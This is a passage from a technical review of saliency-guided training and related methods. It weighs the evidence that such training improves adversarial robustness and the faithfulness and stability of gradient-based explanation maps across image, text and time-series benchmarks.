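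| Target: class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Target: most similar image | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Target: diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training, length limit | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial training, per-pixel limit | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

This result is the strongest evidence that a loss on the saliency map can produce adversarial robustness by itself, because the gains are large, the test is unlikely to overstate robustness, and networks trained the ordinary way kept no accuracy under attack. Increasing $\lambda$ also made the gradients more image-like and the networks more robust.

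With the diffusion target, the method did even better in two settings where adversarial training performs poorly. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, it kept 66.0% accuracy at length 0.5, compared with 46.3% for the better of two adversarially trained networks. For a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, it kept 61.0%, compared with 43.0%. It also raised the transformer's accuracy on unaltered images to 85.8%, from 80.5% with ordinary training.

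It is less clear that the gradients have to make sense to people. Pointing every gradient towards one arbitrary image per class already gave most of the robustness to length-limited attacks. A possible reason is that $r_c - x$ is exactly the gradient of

$$f_c(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2} \left\| x - r_c \right\|^2$$

which scores an image by its closeness to the representative. The difference between two such class scores has the same gradient everywhere, so the simple targets for the first two methods push the network towards a very smooth classifier. Smoothness could therefore explain part of the gain. Training with targets from the wrong class, or with random images as representatives, would help separate this effect from the value of meaningful directions. Better directions do seem to matter under the per-pixel limit, where the diffusion target did much better than the simple ones.

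### Adding saliency to adversarial training

Several methods train on adversarially attacked images and also use saliency maps. Comparing them with ordinary training mostly measures the benefit of adversarial training, so the relevant baseline is the same adversarial training without saliency maps.

Mangla and colleagues use saliency maps in place of adversarial attacks during training to reduce computation. Their method shifts each pixel of a training image by up to 8/255. Early in training most shifts are random, and later most go against the saliency map, lowering the values of pixels it marks as important. The map can come from another network or from an annotation. With a bounding box, the method eventually darkens everything inside the box and brightens everything outside it, regardless of class. Alternating the method with PGD attacks cuts training time to between 50% and 70% of that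 of normal adversarial training.

Redgrave and Czajka's method, SIP-AT, modifies PGD training by leaving the salient pixels unaltered. They reason that some useful features are easy to attack and that ordinary adversarial training discards them. For CIFAR-10, the saliency maps come from another adversarially trained network and mark the smallest set of pixels that accounts for half of the total gradient.

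Chen and colleagues' method, EGAT, adds several terms to PGD training. One keeps the Grad-CAM map stable under attack, and another pulls the map towards a mask. The default mask is a greyscale copy of the image, so brighter pixels count as more important. This mask needs no annotator, but it would give the snow around a black dog higher values than the dog.

The table also includes two experiments in which Ganz and colleagues added their loss to adversarial training. TRADES, in the fourth row, is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unaltered images against consistency under attack.

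| Study | Data and attack | Adversarial training | With saliency added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mangla and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 5-step PGD at 4/255 | 61.2% | 62.5% | +1.3 |
| Mangla and colleagues | flowers, 5-step PGD at 3/255 | 70.3% | 75.0% | +4.7 |
| Ganz and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet18, AutoAttack at length 0.5 | 60.8% | 61.7% | +0.9 |
| Ganz and colleagues | CIFAR-10, wide ResNet with TRADES, AutoAttack at 8/255 | 43.5% | 45.8% | +2.2 |
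| Redgrave and Czajka | CIFAR-10, ResNet18, AutoAttack at 8/255 | 28.4% | 35.1% | +6.7 |
| Redgrave and Czajka | CIFAR-10, wide ResNet, AutoAttack at 8/255 | 45.5% | 36.5% | −9.0 |
| Redgrave and Czajka | CIFAR-100, ResNet18, AutoAttack at 8/255 | 14.8% | 11.8% | −3.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | average of eight collections, 10-step PGD at 0.02 | 58.1% | 56.5% | −1.6 |

Adversarial training supplies nearly all of the robustness. In Mangla and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, for example, it raised accuracy under attack from 0.3% to 61.2%, and adding saliency raised it another 1.3 points. Saliency alone reached only 3.7%. Saliency had mixed effects across the studies, and some of its gains have other explanations.

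Random noise may explain part of the robustness gain in Mangla and colleagues' experiments. On Tiny ImageNet, training with bounding boxes and no PGD raised accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 1.0% to 9.8%, but uniform noise raised it to 9.5%. On the flower photographs, with outlines of the flowers as masks, noise accounted for a little under half of the gain at 3/255, and about half when the researchers combined the method with PGD training.

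The saliency maps contained some useful information. On CIFAR-100 at 1/255, SmoothGrad maps from an ordinary network led to 39.2% accuracy, compared with 33.2% for noise. But the type of map mattered a lot. On CIFAR-10, guided backpropagation maps from an ordinary network lowered accuracy at 1/255 from 47.7% to 10.9%, while maps from an adversarially trained network with the same architecture raised it to 63.3%. Some of that added robustness may have come from the adversarial training of the network that produced the maps. The 5-step attack is also fairly weak, and the study has no AutoAttack results.

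SIP-AT consistently achieved higher accuracy on unaltered images than standard PGD training, for example 82.3% instead of 74.4% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. It also helped against very small adversarial changes in most experiments. Redgrave and Czajka argue that these small changes matter most, because the 330 people in their detection study noticed changes of 8/255 more than 80% of the time but almost always missed the smallest ones.

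These gains may come from weakening the training attack rather than from protecting the right pixels. PART does nearly the opposite of SIP-AT by weakening the attack outside the important regions. Its accuracy was 80.0% on unaltered images and 34.9% at 8/255, close to SIP-AT's 82.3% and 35.1%. On bird photographs, a method that uses weaker attacks and no saliency was more robust at 8/255 than SIP-AT with human outlines of the birds, for both networks. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen pixels would test whether the saliency map matters.

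The baseline also seems weak. Ganz and colleagues' ResNet18 with ordinary per-pixel adversarial training scored 82.5% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 37.6% at 8/255 under AutoAttack. It matched SIP-AT on unaltered images and beat it under attack, without using saliency. The two studies trained their networks differently, so the comparison is not controlled, but it suggests that better tuning could produce the same improvement.

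Chen and colleagues tested EGAT by removing parts of its loss one at a time. On the LabelMe photographs, accuracy under attack was 55.7% with or without the mask loss, which compares the saliency map with the mask, but fell to 11.3% without the adversarial part. They acknowledge that removing the mask loss can make the network more robust, and recommend keeping it where people need the explanations. The version without the mask loss still keeps the maps stable under attack and uses saliency in another term, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit from those parts. EGAT's advantage looks much larger in the main comparison because none of the six methods it beats there is standard PGD training.

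RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, most commonly with perturbations of up to 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% in 2024, using adversarial training with much larger networks and many synthetic images. The best comparable result in this report is 45.8%, from TRADES with aligned gradients. The SGT studies, Mangla and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues used other attacks, so their figures cannot be compared with these. Ganz and colleagues' gain of 2.2 points is the most credible sign that saliency can improve adversarial training, but they started from a network some 30 points below the 2024 result. A stronger network's gradients may already be aligned well enough to leave little room for improvement.

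## Measurements of the explanations themselves

Ismail and colleagues designed the SGT procedure to improve saliency maps, so the most relevant tests measure the maps. A cleaner map is not necessarily more faithful. For example, deleting everything except the highest-scoring pixel makes any map very clean but discards most of its information about the model. Ismail and colleagues tested how clean and how faithful the maps were on images, text and artificial time series, and averaged their results over five runs.

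### Deleting pixels from digits

For photographs, the evidence only covers how clean the maps look. Ismail and colleagues show example maps for CIFAR-10 and a set of bird pictures, and report that SGT moves most gradients closer to zero and leaves a few large ones. Accuracy hardly changed, from 92.0% to 91.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.6% to 96.9% on the birds.

A deletion test on handwritten digits measured how faithful the maps were. The test painted the highest-scoring pixels black, like the background, and recorded accuracy as the number of painted pixels grew. Accuracy fell faster after saliency guided training (SGT) than after ordinary training for every kind of gradient-based map tested. For plain gradient maps, the area under the accuracy curve, where smaller is better, was 3,360 after ordinary training and 1,818 after SGT. A network given ordinary training followed by a round of SGT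 scored 2,259.

Ismail and colleagues used only digits because they distrust the deletion test on other images. They compared three versions of it on an ordinarily trained digit network. The first painted pixels black, the second replaced them with the average pixel value, and the third used the average value and also retrained the network, as ROAR does. Neither version with the average value gave a curve like the one for black. They treat the black curve as correct because uninformative pixels in this dataset are black. They conclude that deletion and retraining tests may mislead unless researchers know what uninformative input looks like, which nobody knows for photographs.

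Later researchers share the concern about fixed replacement values. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) recommends replacements that keep the image realistic, such as those produced by ROAD, which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. For vision transformers, it recommends hiding patches from the attention mechanism instead of painting over them.

Black is not a neutral choice for digits either, because a half-erased 7 is still unfamiliar to the network. Painting a black pixel black also changes nothing, so the test cannot detect when a network depends on an empty space, such as the gap at the top that separates a 4 from a 9. A map that marks this gap may be faithful, but marking it does not improve the map's score. If SGT shifts a network's gradients from empty spaces to strokes, its score can improve even if the old map was equally faithful to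 the old network.

### Removing words from texts

For text, Ismail and colleagues used two measures from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language models. Let $R$ be the highest-scoring words of a text $X$, and let $f_j$ be the probability that the model gives to class $j$. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f_j(X) - f_j(X \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f_j(X) - f_j(R)$$

Suppose the probability is 0.90 for the whole text, 0.50 without the marked words and 0.85 with only the marked words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.40 and sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful map should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the marked words lowers the probability a lot, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those words barely lowers it. The reported scores are averages over five choices of $R$, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

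The table gives the scores for LSTM networks, with ordinary training first and SGT second.

| Words ranked by | Film reviews, comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Film reviews, sufficiency (lower is better) | FEVER, comprehensiveness | FEVER, sufficiency | e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | e-SNLI, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.200 → 0.240 | 0.042 → 0.013 | 0.007 → 0.008 | 0.012 → 0.011 | 0.117 → 0.126 | 0.420 → 0.387 |
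| Integrated gradients | 0.265 → 0.306 | 0.054 → 0.002 | 0.008 → 0.009 | 0.005 → 0.004 | 0.099 → 0.104 | 0.461 → 0.419 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.198 → 0.256 | 0.034 → 0.008 | 0.007 → 0.008 | 0.006 → 0.006 | 0.117 → 0.118 | 0.476 → 0.455 |
| Random choice | 0.056 | 0.294 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.058 | 0.366 |

SGT improved both scores on the film reviews for all three kinds of map. On FEVER, a fact-checking task, no score changed by more than 0.001. Removing the highest-scoring words in FEVER lowered the probability by less than one percentage point on average, so the test had very little to measure.

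On FEVER and e-SNLI (a sentence-pair task), randomly chosen words had better sufficiency than the words that any of the saliency maps ranked highest, for both networks. On e-SNLI, SGT improved the gradient map's sufficiency from 0.420 to 0.387 (lower is better), but random words scored 0.366. Ismail and colleagues suggest that the weak sufficiency results may come from shortening the text so much. This does not explain why random words did better, since they leave a text that is just as short.

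The table also compares two networks but has only one random baseline per dataset. If the SGT network is more sensitive to the removal of any words, its comprehensiveness will rise even if its maps are no better. A separate random baseline for each network would have helped detect this.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, identify a more general problem with comparing such scores between models. They give two linear models of four features, each equal to 1:

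$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

The exact importance of each feature is its weight, so both models can have a perfectly faithful map. Removing the features of $f_1$ from most to least important lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The average for $f_2$ is 0.90. Sufficiency, where lower is better, is 0.50 for $f_1$ and 0.35 for $f_2$. $f_2$ does better on both measures only because it relies mostly on one feature.

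This matters for SGT because its loss favours dependence on few features. An increase in comprehensiveness from 0.200 to 0.240 could mean that the maps improved or that the network now uses fewer words. Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score by the lowest and highest values that any ordering of the features could reach on the same model and input:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

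With this correction, the perfect maps of both linear models have a comprehensiveness of 1. Finding the exact limits requires trying every ordering, which is feasible only for texts of up to about 12 words. For longer texts, the limits are estimated with a search that keeps only the most promising orderings. Across 12 language models, the correction could substantially change which models appeared to have the most faithful maps. Nobody appears to have applied the correction to the SGT results.

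### Time series with known answers

Ismail and colleagues also built ten artificial datasets in which they knew which values were informative. Each example has 50 features at 50 time steps. They added 1 to the informative values for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so only those values revealed the class. The datasets differ in the size and position of the informative region and in whether it moves between examples.

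Precision measures how much of a map's saliency falls on informative cells, and recall measures how much of the informative region the map finds. The researchers replaced increasing numbers of high-scoring cells with uninformative values from the original distribution and computed the area under each curve. They then subtracted the result for a random ranking on the same network, so a score of zero is no better than chance. The text experiments lacked this separate baseline. The table gives averages over the ten datasets, with ordinary training first and SGT second.

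| Network | Precision, gradient | Precision, integrated gradients | Recall, gradient | Recall, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.113 → −0.119 | −0.083 → −0.024 | −0.017 → 0.019 | 0.062 → 0.121 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.060 → 0.118 | 0.188 → 0.245 | 0.075 → 0.136 | 0.185 → 0.198 |
| Convolutional | 0.106 → 0.168 | 0.233 → 0.291 | 0.125 → 0.171 | 0.191 → 0.210 |
| Transformer | −0.054 → −0.062 | 0.061 → 0.044 | 0.102 → 0.104 | 0.182 → 0.176 |

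Each network has 12 scores, precision and recall for each of six kinds of map. SGT improved 11 of them for the convolutional network and all 12 for the LSTM with input-cell attention, a mechanism that gives the network access to earlier time steps. It lowered 9 of the 12 for the transformer. The paper's supplement reports that SGT improved the transformer's recall, but average recall fell for four of the six kinds of map. The plain LSTM's precision stayed below chance for all six kinds of map, with or without SGT.

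The averages combine very different results across datasets. When few features were informative, SGT raised the precision of the convolutional network's gradient maps from 0.058 to 0.244. On a dataset where the position of the informative time steps determined the class, it lowered precision from 0.115 to 0.072. The share of masked features also varied between datasets and networks. A developer working with real data would not know which cells were informative, so they could not use these scores to choose what share to mask.

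A separate experiment varied whether the informative region came early, in the middle or late in the series. The maps of an ordinary LSTM were best at locating the region when it came late, and SGT removed this bias.

Precision and recall compare the map with the data rather than the model. Every network classified at least 99% of the test examples correctly, and a network could probably reach that accuracy using only some of the informative cells. A map that marks only the cells the network uses would then be faithful but have low recall. Precision is the better indicator of faithfulness here, since an accurate network is unlikely to use the uninformative cells.

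### How much of the gain comes from the test

SGT trains a network to keep its output unchanged when its lowest-gradient features change. The sufficiency test removes the lowest-scoring words and checks whether the output stays the same, which is close to measuring the training loss on new texts. For film reviews, training replaced 60% of the words, and the mildest version of the test removed 50%. Part of the improvement in sufficiency therefore comes from training on nearly the same task as the test.

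If removing low-scoring words leaves the output unchanged, their low scores are correct for that kind of change. But the test cannot establish that the scores are correct for other changes, or that selecting words by gradient was necessary. In Ying and colleagues' experiment on visual question answering, training with randomly hidden regions improved a similar measure almost as much as SGT did. The small effects on FEVER show that SGT does not guarantee a better score.

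Comprehensiveness and the deletion test on digits are less directly tied to the training because they remove the highest-scoring features, but they still favour networks that depend on few features. The time-series scores are the least affected by this problem because they use known positions. On these scores, the benefit depended strongly on the network.

A test can also avoid saliency maps entirely. *Saliency-R1* (2026) trained a vision-language model with a reward for placing its saliency on relevant regions, then added noise to either the foreground or the background of test images. Compared with the original model, the trained model lost more accuracy from foreground noise and less from background noise. This is good evidence that the model's dependence shifted towards the foreground, but it does not show whether the map for any one image ranks the pixels correctly.

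### Stronger masking and decorrelated features

*SCAAT* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) replaces SGT's random masking with a four-step PGD attack, which alters the pixels with the lowest gradients in each training image to change the output as much as possible. The loss penalises the difference between the outputs for the original and altered images. The share of pixels open to attack rises when the network still classifies the altered image correctly and falls when it does not.

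The test of the maps replaces regions with random pixels, up to 20% of the image. The first measure is the average drop in the prediction score when the regions with the lowest saliency are replaced first. The second is the drop when the regions with the highest saliency are replaced first, divided by the first measure. If this ratio was computed from the averages, multiplying the two measures gives the average drop for the highest-saliency regions. The table gives the results for ResNet18 gradient maps on datasets including PCAM, a collection of lymph node tissue images.

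| Data | Training | Drop, lowest first | Ratio | Implied drop, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.220 | 2.18 | 0.48 |
| | SGT | 0.0146 | 17.1 | 0.25 |
| | SCAAT | 0.00018 | 960 | 0.17 |
| PCAM | Ordinary | 0.0032 | 78.1 | 0.25 |
| | SGT | 0.00625 | 38.4 | 0.24 |
| | SCAAT | 0.00023 | 1,030 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.0852 | 3.84 | 0.33 |
| | SGT | 0.0421 | 5.13 | 0.22 |
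| | SCAAT | 0.00098 | 321 | 0.31 |

SCAAT's very large ratios improved only because its training directly reduces the networks' response to low-scoring regions. The last column did not rise on any dataset. The ratio can also grow without limit as this response approaches zero. Lowering the response from 0.001 to 0.0001 multiplies the ratio by ten, though both values are negligible.

SGT improved the ratio on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but halved it on PCAM, where the network became more sensitive to low-scoring regions. In these experiments, SGT lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 68.7% to 65.3%, while SCAAT lowered it only to 68.2%. Training with SCAAT took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, or 1.4 times with a one-step attack. Xu and colleagues' main comparison does not include standard adversarial training or attacks on randomly chosen pixels, so it does not establish that the choice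 of pixels matters.

*SaliencyDecor* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour et al., 2026) attributes noisy maps to correlations between a network's internal features. It argues that if several features carry the same information, the gradient spreads across all of them. The method extends SGT-style training with a whitening step, which makes the features in each group of 64 uncorrelated and equal in variance, and a loss term that penalises any remaining correlation.

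On the digit deletion test, the area under the curve was 5,353 for ordinary training, 4,459 for SGT and 3,707 for SaliencyDecor. SGT reduced the area by 17%, compared with 46% in Ismail and colleagues' experiment, so the size of its benefit seems to depend heavily on the setup. SaliencyDecor raised the accuracy of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 from 94.6% to 95.1%, while SGT lowered it to 92.8%.

The evidence about faithfulness comes only from the digits. For the other datasets, Karkehabadi and colleagues show maps that look sharper and more focused on the object. Their ablation experiments measure only accuracy, so it is unclear whether whitening, masking or the combination improved the deletion score. Whitening without masking reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 81.4%.

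### Maps of adversarially trained networks

The best evidence that training can make gradient maps more faithful comes from adversarial training. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) modified ROAR by training one new network on images that kept only a map's highest-scoring pixels and another on images that kept only its lowest-scoring pixels. If the map ranks useful pixels first, the first network should be more accurate. A random ranking gives no difference on average.

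Gradient maps of ordinary networks passed on one dataset, but on others they could fail so badly that the lowest-scoring pixels were more useful than the highest-scoring ones. Maps of adversarially trained networks passed consistently. Because this test trains new networks, the original network's tolerance of masked inputs cannot inflate the score. However, the new networks may use different pixels from the original.

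Shah and colleagues then built images with two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a digit that determines the class, and the other contains the same pattern in every image. The digit is in the top block in some images and the bottom block in others. Gradient maps of ordinary networks marked both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks marked only the digit. They attribute the marks on the pattern block to feature leakage, in which the map for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. They proved that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the task for very wide networks with one hidden layer.

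The ordinary network's map may still describe that network accurately. If a digit could appear in the other block, small changes there may affect the output, which is what a gradient measures. Adversarial training may have removed that sensitivity, in which case each map accurately describes its own network.

### Stable under noise, unstable under attack

An attacker can greatly change a saliency map by altering the image slightly, without changing the predicted class. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) measured this change as the overlap between the highest-scoring quarter of the pixels before and after an attack. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 25%. On handwritten digits, the overlap was 57.3% for an ordinary network and 58.5% for an adversarially trained one, so training the network to keep its predictions stable did little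 to protect its maps.

Training the map directly worked much better. Levine and colleagues used the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \left\| g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \right\|_2^2$$

where $g$ is the gradient map and $\tilde{x}$ is an image that an attacker has altered to change the map. The overlap rose above 80%, and accuracy fell only slightly.

They also proved a guarantee for a post hoc method, which needs no retraining. It makes many noisy copies of an image, sets the highest-scoring pixels in each copy's map to 1 and the rest to 0, and averages the results. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the attacker can move the image by at most a distance $\rho$. If pixels $i$ and $j$ have average scores $h_i$ and $h_j$, pixel $i$ will still score at least as high as pixel $j$ after any such attack if

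$$\Phi\left( \Phi^{-1}(h_i) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma} \right) \ge h_j$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\rho = 0.03$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, a pixel with a score of 0.90 is certain to stay ahead of every pixel with a score of 0.83 or less. This applies to the exact averages. With the 50 copies normally used for SmoothGrad, the estimates are too uncertain for a useful guarantee, so Levine and colleagues used 8,192. The guarantee says nothing about faithfulness, since a map that ignored the image would be perfectly stable.

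Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, return to the effect of training. They begin with a one-layer model $f(x) = H(\langle w, x \rangle)$, whose gradient is $H'(\langle w, x \rangle)\, w$. The slope $H'$ cannot change faster than the largest value of $|H''|$ allows, so moving from $x$ to $x'$ changes the map by at most

$$\left( \sup_z |H''(z)| \right) \|w\|^2\, \|x' - x\|$$

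For the logistic function, the largest value of $|H''|$ is about 0.096, so with weights $(1, 2)$ and a move of length 0.1, the map can change by at most 0.048. Doubling the weights makes this limit four times as large. The analysis suggests that training should make the model less curved, but it explains little about deep networks. The main concern in practice is that the ranking of the pixels is unstable, which cannot happen in a one-layer model because the map always points along $w$ and only its overall size can change.

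Bhusal and colleagues then compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a smoothing block. This block blurs the feature maps after an early layer, mixes the blurred maps, and adds the result to the originals. The table gives the results for gradient maps on 1,000 images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly. The Gini coefficient measures sparsity. Relative output stability (ROS) compares the change in the map with the change in the logits (lower is better). ROAD measures faithfulness (higher is better).

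| Data | Training | Accuracy | Gini | ROS | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| | With smoothing | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| | With smoothing | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
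| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| | With smoothing | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser, most clearly on the two datasets of small images. It also made them more stable to random noise added to the image, and smoothing improved this further. But ROS worsened, which Bhusal and colleagues describe as a trade-off between sparsity and stability.

The trade-off may partly arise because ROS divides the change in the map by the change in the logits. Suppose noise changes an ordinary network's map by 20% and its logits by 2, a ratio of 0.1. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 10% and 0.5, the ratio rises to 0.2 although the map is twice as stable. Adversarial training is meant to make the output less sensitive, so it tends to shrink the denominator. Adding smoothing to adversarial training improved ROS, but only from 2.55 to 2.54 on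 CIFAR-10, and the combination never matched ordinary training for gradient maps.

The gains in faithfulness were small and uneven. For integrated gradients, adversarial training raised ROAD from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10, but adversarial training with smoothing lowered it from 0.32 to 0.28 on Fashion-MNIST. Edin and colleagues' objection also applies to these comparisons between networks. The loss of accuracy was large, reaching almost 30 percentage points on ImageNette. The map scores don't reflect this loss because they come only from images that every network classified correctly.

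Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate gradient maps for 20 images on a scale of 1 to 5. When asked whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision, the students gave average ratings of 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. Their average ratings for trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand.

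The students clearly preferred the cleaner maps, but they did not have to predict the network's behaviour or find its mistakes, so their ratings are evidence of plausibility. Higher trust is not necessarily an improvement, since the networks with the more trusted maps were less accurate. Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments had already shown that faithfulness does not always rise with plausibility.

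### Changing the map or changing the model

SmoothGrad can also produce cleaner maps, without changing the network's weights or accuracy. It needs about 50 gradient computations for each explained image, whereas SGT needs only one but makes training longer. In Ismail and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, SGT added about 108 minutes of training. Judging by the speed of ordinary training on the same graphics card, SmoothGrad could produce maps for roughly 270,000 images in that time. SGT therefore takes less computing time overall only if someone wants a very large number of explanations.

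Switching to a better post hoc method sometimes improves the scores more than SGT does. On the film reviews, SGT raised the comprehensiveness of gradient maps from 0.200 to 0.240, but integrated gradients scored 0.265 on the network trained without SGT. For the convolutional time-series network, SGT raised the precision of gradient maps from 0.106 to 0.168, but integrated gradients reached 0.233 without SGT. Comparing two maps of the same network avoids Edin and colleagues' objection, because the highest and lowest possible scores are the same for both maps.

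SmoothGrad had mixed results. On ordinary networks, it raised Xu and colleagues' ratio from 78.1 to 90.0 on PCAM, where SGT lowered it to 38.4. On ImageNet it raised the ratio to 4.66, close to SGT's 5.13, but on CIFAR-10 it reached only 2.72, against 17.1 for SGT. It did not improve comprehensiveness on the film reviews, and it lowered precision on the convolutional time-series network. The best film-review scores came from applying a post hoc method, integrated gradients, to the SGT network.

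In the two-weight example, the gradient map correctly marks both features for the model $(1, 2)$ and only one for $(3, 0)$. The second map is cleaner, but it does not explain the first model's decisions. Similarly, if a bank has used a model to reject a loan application, retraining the model with SGT cannot explain the rejection. SmoothGrad can at least describe the model the bank used, although its map is an average over noisy copies of the input and may miss how the model behaves at the exact input.

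A developer who has not yet chosen a model may reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy for one that is easier to explain. The developer would still have to test whether the final model's saliency maps are faithful, because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes, using saliency during training does not replace those tests.
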